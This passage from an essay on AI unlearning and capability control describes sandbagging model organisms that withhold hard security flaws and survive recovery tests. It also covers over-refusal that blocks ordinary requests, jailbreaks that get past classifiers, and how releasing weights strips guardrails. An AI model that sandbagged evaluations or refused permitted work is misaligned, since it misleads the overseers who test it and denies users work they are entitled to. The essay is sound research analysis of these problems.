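Much of the knowledge in the last result came with the transplant, so the result doesn't prove that the facts had survived elsewhere in the network. When the researchers made the same transplant into a model trained on text without those names, its recall rose from 3% to 60%.

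No method in the study was at once selective, durable and harmless to neighbouring skills, and Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone can't yet justify releasing a dangerous model's weights. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and the knowledge they removed wasn't hazardous, so the results could differ for a larger model or another topic. However, most methods also failed in Che and colleagues' experiments, where the knowledge that came back was real hazardous biology.

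### When recovery fails

A failed attempt at recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. TAR, the last method in Che and colleagues' table, was designed to withstand retraining, and the best attack raised its score only from 28% to 36%. But the model also scored just 1.2 out of 10 in conversation and often struggled to write fluent sentences. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may be too badly damaged to use or relearn anything.

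One way to check for this is to teach the model something new. Proud and Fram taught eight invented facts to the original model and to models treated with the feature-editing method. The original learned six and the treated models learned five, so the treated models could evidently still learn.

A recovery test may also fail because it is too weak. Proud and Fram didn't run recovery tests on one of their methods because the same tests couldn't undo even half of ordinary RMU's effect on those facts. If a test can't recover knowledge from a model that is probably hiding it, its failure on another model isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model to check for this weakness, but they warn that their test could still miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a network.

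Small changes in a test can reverse its result. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a reasoning model that researchers had trained to stop deceiving and strengthened against relearning. The model gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after retraining on ten examples of deception, and over 80% of the time after retraining on 25. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the unlearned models it tested could withstand retraining on hazardous biology once the researchers had tried a wide enough range of training settings.

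Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Proud and Fram strengthened three models against a technique that removes refusals by editing the weights, and the models still refused 89% to 99.9% of the time when it was applied. But fine-tuning removed most of their refusals within eight steps, just as it did for three models without the extra protection.

A developer who reports that a capability didn't return should say how much retraining was tried, on what data, and whether the same test found a capability known to be hidden in another model. By this standard, the best evidence of removal so far comes from models trained without the target text, such as those trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted retraining much longer than circuit-broken models.

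### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these tests assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model may instead give wrong answers when it could give right ones, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is a disposition, but on a test it looks like a missing capability, so it can make a failed removal look successful or a protected skill look damaged.

Unlearning can also suppress knowledge without removing it. Proud and Fram trained their geography models to name the wrong city if someone removed the models' refusals. A tester who asked for the capital of Canada and got "Toronto" might think the model had forgotten Ottawa, when it had only learned not to give that answer.

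A score well below chance is a sign of suppression. On 100 four-choice questions, guessing gives about 25 right answers, with a standard error of about 4. A model that answers every question and gets only 10 right is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. The tester has to exclude refusals and blank answers first, because these can also push a score below 25%. A model that avoids only some of the right answers could still score 25%, the same as one that is guessing.

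Brief retraining usually exposes sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that researchers built to underperform so that others could practise detecting sandbagging. The models reported easy security flaws in computer code but withheld the hard ones, which they had identified in their written reasoning. At first, fine-tuning on almost any data, even unrelated data, stopped this behaviour, but an additional stage of training made it persist.

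Models can therefore keep sandbagging through a recovery test. In this case, the models' written reasoning still showed that they could find the hard flaws. Someone who saw only their final reports could retrain them, find no improvement, and wrongly conclude that they never had the skill.

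## Should alignment methods treat the cases separately?

Developers usually teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests in the same stages of training. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou, Krueger and Weller (2026) argue that these are separate goals. Alignment makes a model follow people's intentions and values, while capability control limits what anyone can get the model to do.

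### Limits that hold in every context

The right response from an aligned model often depends on who is asking and why. A realistic phishing email, for example, can be used to train a company's employees in security or to commit fraud. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational, and the model usually can't verify what they say.

Siddiqui and colleagues want some limits to apply regardless of context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be unavailable to everyone, whether a teacher, a novelist or a virologist. Such a limit would also have to hold against people trying to get around it, so developers have to test capability control against attacks, as Proud and Fram do.

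Developers who treat capability control as part of alignment will tend to look for solutions only in post-training. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend three layers of protection: filtering the training data, changing the model's weights or activations, and putting guardrails around the finished system, such as classifiers that check requests or limits on the tools an agent may use. But filters miss documents, further training can reverse changes to the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the guardrails.

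Several layers of safeguards are better than one only if they don't always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide. For three layers, the figures are 0.1% and 10%. Publishing a model's weights removes the guardrails and exposes the second layer to retraining, so a developer who releases weights may be relying on the data filter alone.

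### Does capability control cause most of the tax?

Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the alignment tax, especially the loss of performance, comes from capability control. They can't show this directly, because current training mixes capability control with alignment. Their main evidence is over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to kill a Python process. The model can still follow instructions, but its safety training makes it refuse this one.

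Anthropic's Fable and Mythos allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the weights are identical, none of that loss can come from damage to the model.

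Other losses have little to do with capability control. Training made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension and French translation but left it able to write toxic text on request. Training Llama to resist pressure from users made it much worse at updating on evidence in fact-checking, although that training wasn't meant to remove a hazardous capability.

The experiments on safety tuning can support either side, depending on what "comes from" means. Siddiqui and colleagues count refusal training as capability control. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a model avoided most of the loss from training on one set of refusals by first rewriting them in its own words. The original loss wouldn't have happened without refusal training, so in that sense the training caused it. But most of the loss came from how the developers taught the model to refuse, and a developer who attributed it to the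 goal of refusal might accept it as necessary for safety.

"Most of the tax" is also unclear when helpfulness training raises a model's scores, because the total tax compared with the pretrained model can then be negative even though capability control lowers them.

To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train four copies of a model: one with neither kind of training, two with one kind each, and one with both. If capability control lowered the score by one point by itself but by 3.5 points when combined with helpfulness training, the extra 2.5 points would come from the combination. Researchers who accounted for the two goals separately couldn't assign those 2.5 points to either one.

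### Why not rely on a well-aligned model?

One argument against removing dangerous knowledge is that good judgement makes removal unnecessary and is more precise than any deletion. A well-aligned model would refuse to help build a weapon even if it knew how. It could also use the same knowledge to help a vaccine researcher, teach a nursing student, or notice that a series of innocent-looking questions was leading to something dangerous. A model without the knowledge can't do these things well.

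Medicine offers examples of why context matters. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A rule against helping to isolate toxins for any purpose would have prohibited help with that research.

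Siddiqui and colleagues call the belief that alignment is enough "at best suboptimal, and at worst catastrophic". They argue that a model that responds to context can be given false context, so it also needs a fixed limit. This is a strong argument because better values don't solve the problem. A model whose values lead it to help only legitimate researchers will still help an impostor whose story it can't check. And if the weights are public, an attacker doesn't need a story, since brief fine-tuning can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

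However, the reply only justifies absolute limits on things nobody should get from a model in any context. Instructions for making a pathogen deadlier probably qualify, but expert virology doesn't, because vaccine researchers need it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that absolute limits on dual-use knowledge are hard to set without harming legitimate work. For contested capabilities, the fact that people can lie about their purpose is as much a reason to check their claims as to remove the capability.

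### Is knowledge too interconnected to remove?

A second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too spread out and interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous part without harming general reasoning. Several experiments suggest this. Unlearning law also removed most of a model's knowledge of jurisprudence, and attempts to remove Perl often damaged Bash. Even a clean removal might not last. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model could rebuild a dangerous capability by combining the harmless facts and reasoning steps that remain. If so, protecting the model's reasoning may make the capability easier to recover.

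Siddiqui and colleagues answer that even imperfect removal is worthwhile, because it makes the capability harder to recover. Most realistic attackers have limited time, skill and computing power.

How much this helps depends on whether every attacker has to do the work of restoring the capability. If a company runs the model on its own servers, each attacker has to find a way past its defences, and the company can close their accounts. If the weights are public, one skilled group could spend 300 hours restoring the capability and then publish the restored model for everyone else to download. Removal from a public model therefore has to be hard enough to undo that it deters the most capable group that would share the result, which is a much higher standard than deterring a typical attacker.

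The reply also addresses only security, while the objection is partly about damage, where the evidence is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining with only minor effects on general tests, so removal doesn't have to harm general reasoning. Knowledge close to the target is much harder to protect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, introductory virology was lost too. The objection is too pessimistic about mathematics and history, but serious for anyone who teaches or studies viruses.

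### Do customers care why a skill is missing?

A third objection is that the distinction doesn't matter in a competitive market. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that companies in highly competitive markets can't sustain a significant alignment tax. A biologist who gets no help with an experiment will try another company's model, whether the first company removed the skill deliberately or damaged it by accident.

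Dung and Mai say that a safety technique can fail because developers are unwilling or unable to accept its safety tax. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of building better ones are so great that many developers would ignore the proposal. Only the total tax seems to matter for predicting whether companies will adopt a safety method.

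The total loss of usefulness is a poor guide to what customers will do, though the objection is right that good intentions don't bring them back. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who pay the same amount, and 20 of them are biologists. One safety method makes the model useless to the biologists and affects nobody else. Another makes it 2% less useful to everyone. The average loss is 2% either way. With the first method, the company probably loses the 20 biologists. With the second, it might lose nobody if switching is a nuisance, or a large share of its customers if a rival's model is otherwise identical. Even a company that cares only about revenue needs to know which capabilities a method reduces and who uses them.

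Competition also affects the two kinds of loss differently. If poor safety data has made a model worse at mathematics, a company gains an advantage by fixing the data, so competition encourages the repair. But if a company has removed expert virology from its model, it can win back customers who are biologists only by restoring that capability, so competition encourages it to undo the safety measure. Agreements or laws that bind every developer are therefore more useful for preserving deliberate removals than for repairing accidental losses.

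Removing the most dangerous capabilities may put a company at little competitive disadvantage, because few paying customers want help making a pathogen deadlier. Almost all the revenue a company loses by removing that skill will come from unintended damage to skills that customers do want, so precise removal is valuable commercially as well as scientifically.

### Keeping the capability and checking the user

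A company can also leave a contested capability in the model and restrict who uses it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

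When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Fable 5 reports that it scored similarly to Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger, and similarly to Opus 4.8 where they did.

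This arrangement avoids some of the losses that come with removal. The safeguards don't change the model's weights, so they can't damage its mathematical ability as safety tuning can, and vetted researchers keep the full capability. Mistakes are also easier to correct. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then retrained the classifier and, in August 2026, reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. Anthropic would have had to change the main model again to correct equally broad unlearning.

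The broad block also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax in biology to reduce the time-to-deployment tax for everyone else.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point loss is small, but the table of results includes only Mythos's scores on two cybersecurity tests and a protein-design test, so it doesn't show how much Fable's users lose in the fields where the safeguards intervene most.

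Restricting access shifts the loss onto people without special access whose requests are flagged. In a review of Fable 5's system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that about 5% of a typical user's requests triggered the safeguards. He argues that these users were never going to get Mythos and would realistically have used Opus for everything, so getting Opus only 5% of the time was an improvement.

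That baseline is fair for most users, and even a virologist still gets roughly the help that was available before. But the virologist may be sent to the weaker model for most questions, and may be competing with a laboratory that has Mythos. Anthropic says its programmes are for organisations and teams, so students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. For both models, Anthropic also requires its customers to accept 30 days of data retention by default, which could be a problem for confidential research, although some customers can get an exemption.

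Some of these losses are hard to classify as intended or unwanted. Anthropic's biology classifier has a deliberate safety margin, which blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. The company foresaw and accepted this loss but would be glad to avoid it, so it is part of the tax. A useful test is whether the developer would restore the capability if doing so carried no risk of misuse or missed attacks. The developer would then let the harmless requests through, but would gain nothing by restoring instructions for a weapon.

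Users also need to know when a restriction applies. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 initially limited some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, but later apologised and made the limits visible. paddo describes a similar case in July, when users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Its weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Without a notice, users couldn't easily tell whether the model was restricted or damaged.

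This arrangement is only as secure as its safeguards. Both ordinary users and vetted organisations lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. When the models returned, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real risk may be much lower, because repeated attempts are rarely independent and the company can close suspicious accounts.

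The classifiers cannot protect weights that have been released or stolen, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos's users. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the strongest defence for open-weight models. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has to decide before release which capabilities to remove, while a company that hosts its model can revise that decision later.

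Tiered access doesn't meet Siddiqui and colleagues' standard of a limit that holds in every context, since some people can get from Mythos what is withheld in Fable. But it addresses their main worry about context, because the company checks an organisation's claims outside the conversation. For contested capabilities, tiered access seems better than removal whenever the developer can keep the weights secure. The most dangerous instructions would still need a limit that applied even to vetted users.

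### Does sycophancy fit this division?

Siddiqui and colleagues give hazardous knowledge and unsafe use of tools as examples of capabilities to control. Sycophancy is different because the model should keep the underlying skill. People may want a flattering wedding toast, or dialogue for a courtier in a play. The table compares sycophancy with three other cases.

| | Is it ever appropriate? | What should the developer aim for? | Must this hold against attackers? |
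|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a pathogen deadlier | No | Nobody can get them | Yes |
| Expert virology | Yes, for legitimate research | Legitimate researchers can use it | Yes, if others are to be kept out |
| Flattery | Yes, when someone asks for it | The model doesn't put pleasing people ahead of the truth | Rarely |
| Mathematics | Yes | No loss | No |

Suppressing sycophancy counts as alignment under Siddiqui and colleagues' own test, because whether flattery is appropriate depends on context. But the loss of unprompted flattery is intended, just as the loss of hazardous knowledge is. Capability control and alignment training can each cause both intended losses and damage, so the type of training alone doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

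The tests for success also differ. Removing a weapons recipe has failed if a clever prompt can bring it back, but it isn't a failure if the model flatters a user who asks for a compliment. Making flattery impossible to elicit would probably do more harm than good, since a model has to know what manipulation looks like to help people recognise it.

Firmer limits may be justified when a business uses a model to deal with the public. A company could instruct its chatbot to flatter customers into loans they can't afford, and the customers wouldn't have asked for the flattery or known about the instruction. A developer could forbid this in every context, as Siddiqui and colleagues propose for pathogens, but the limit would restrict what the model does to people without reducing its understanding of them.
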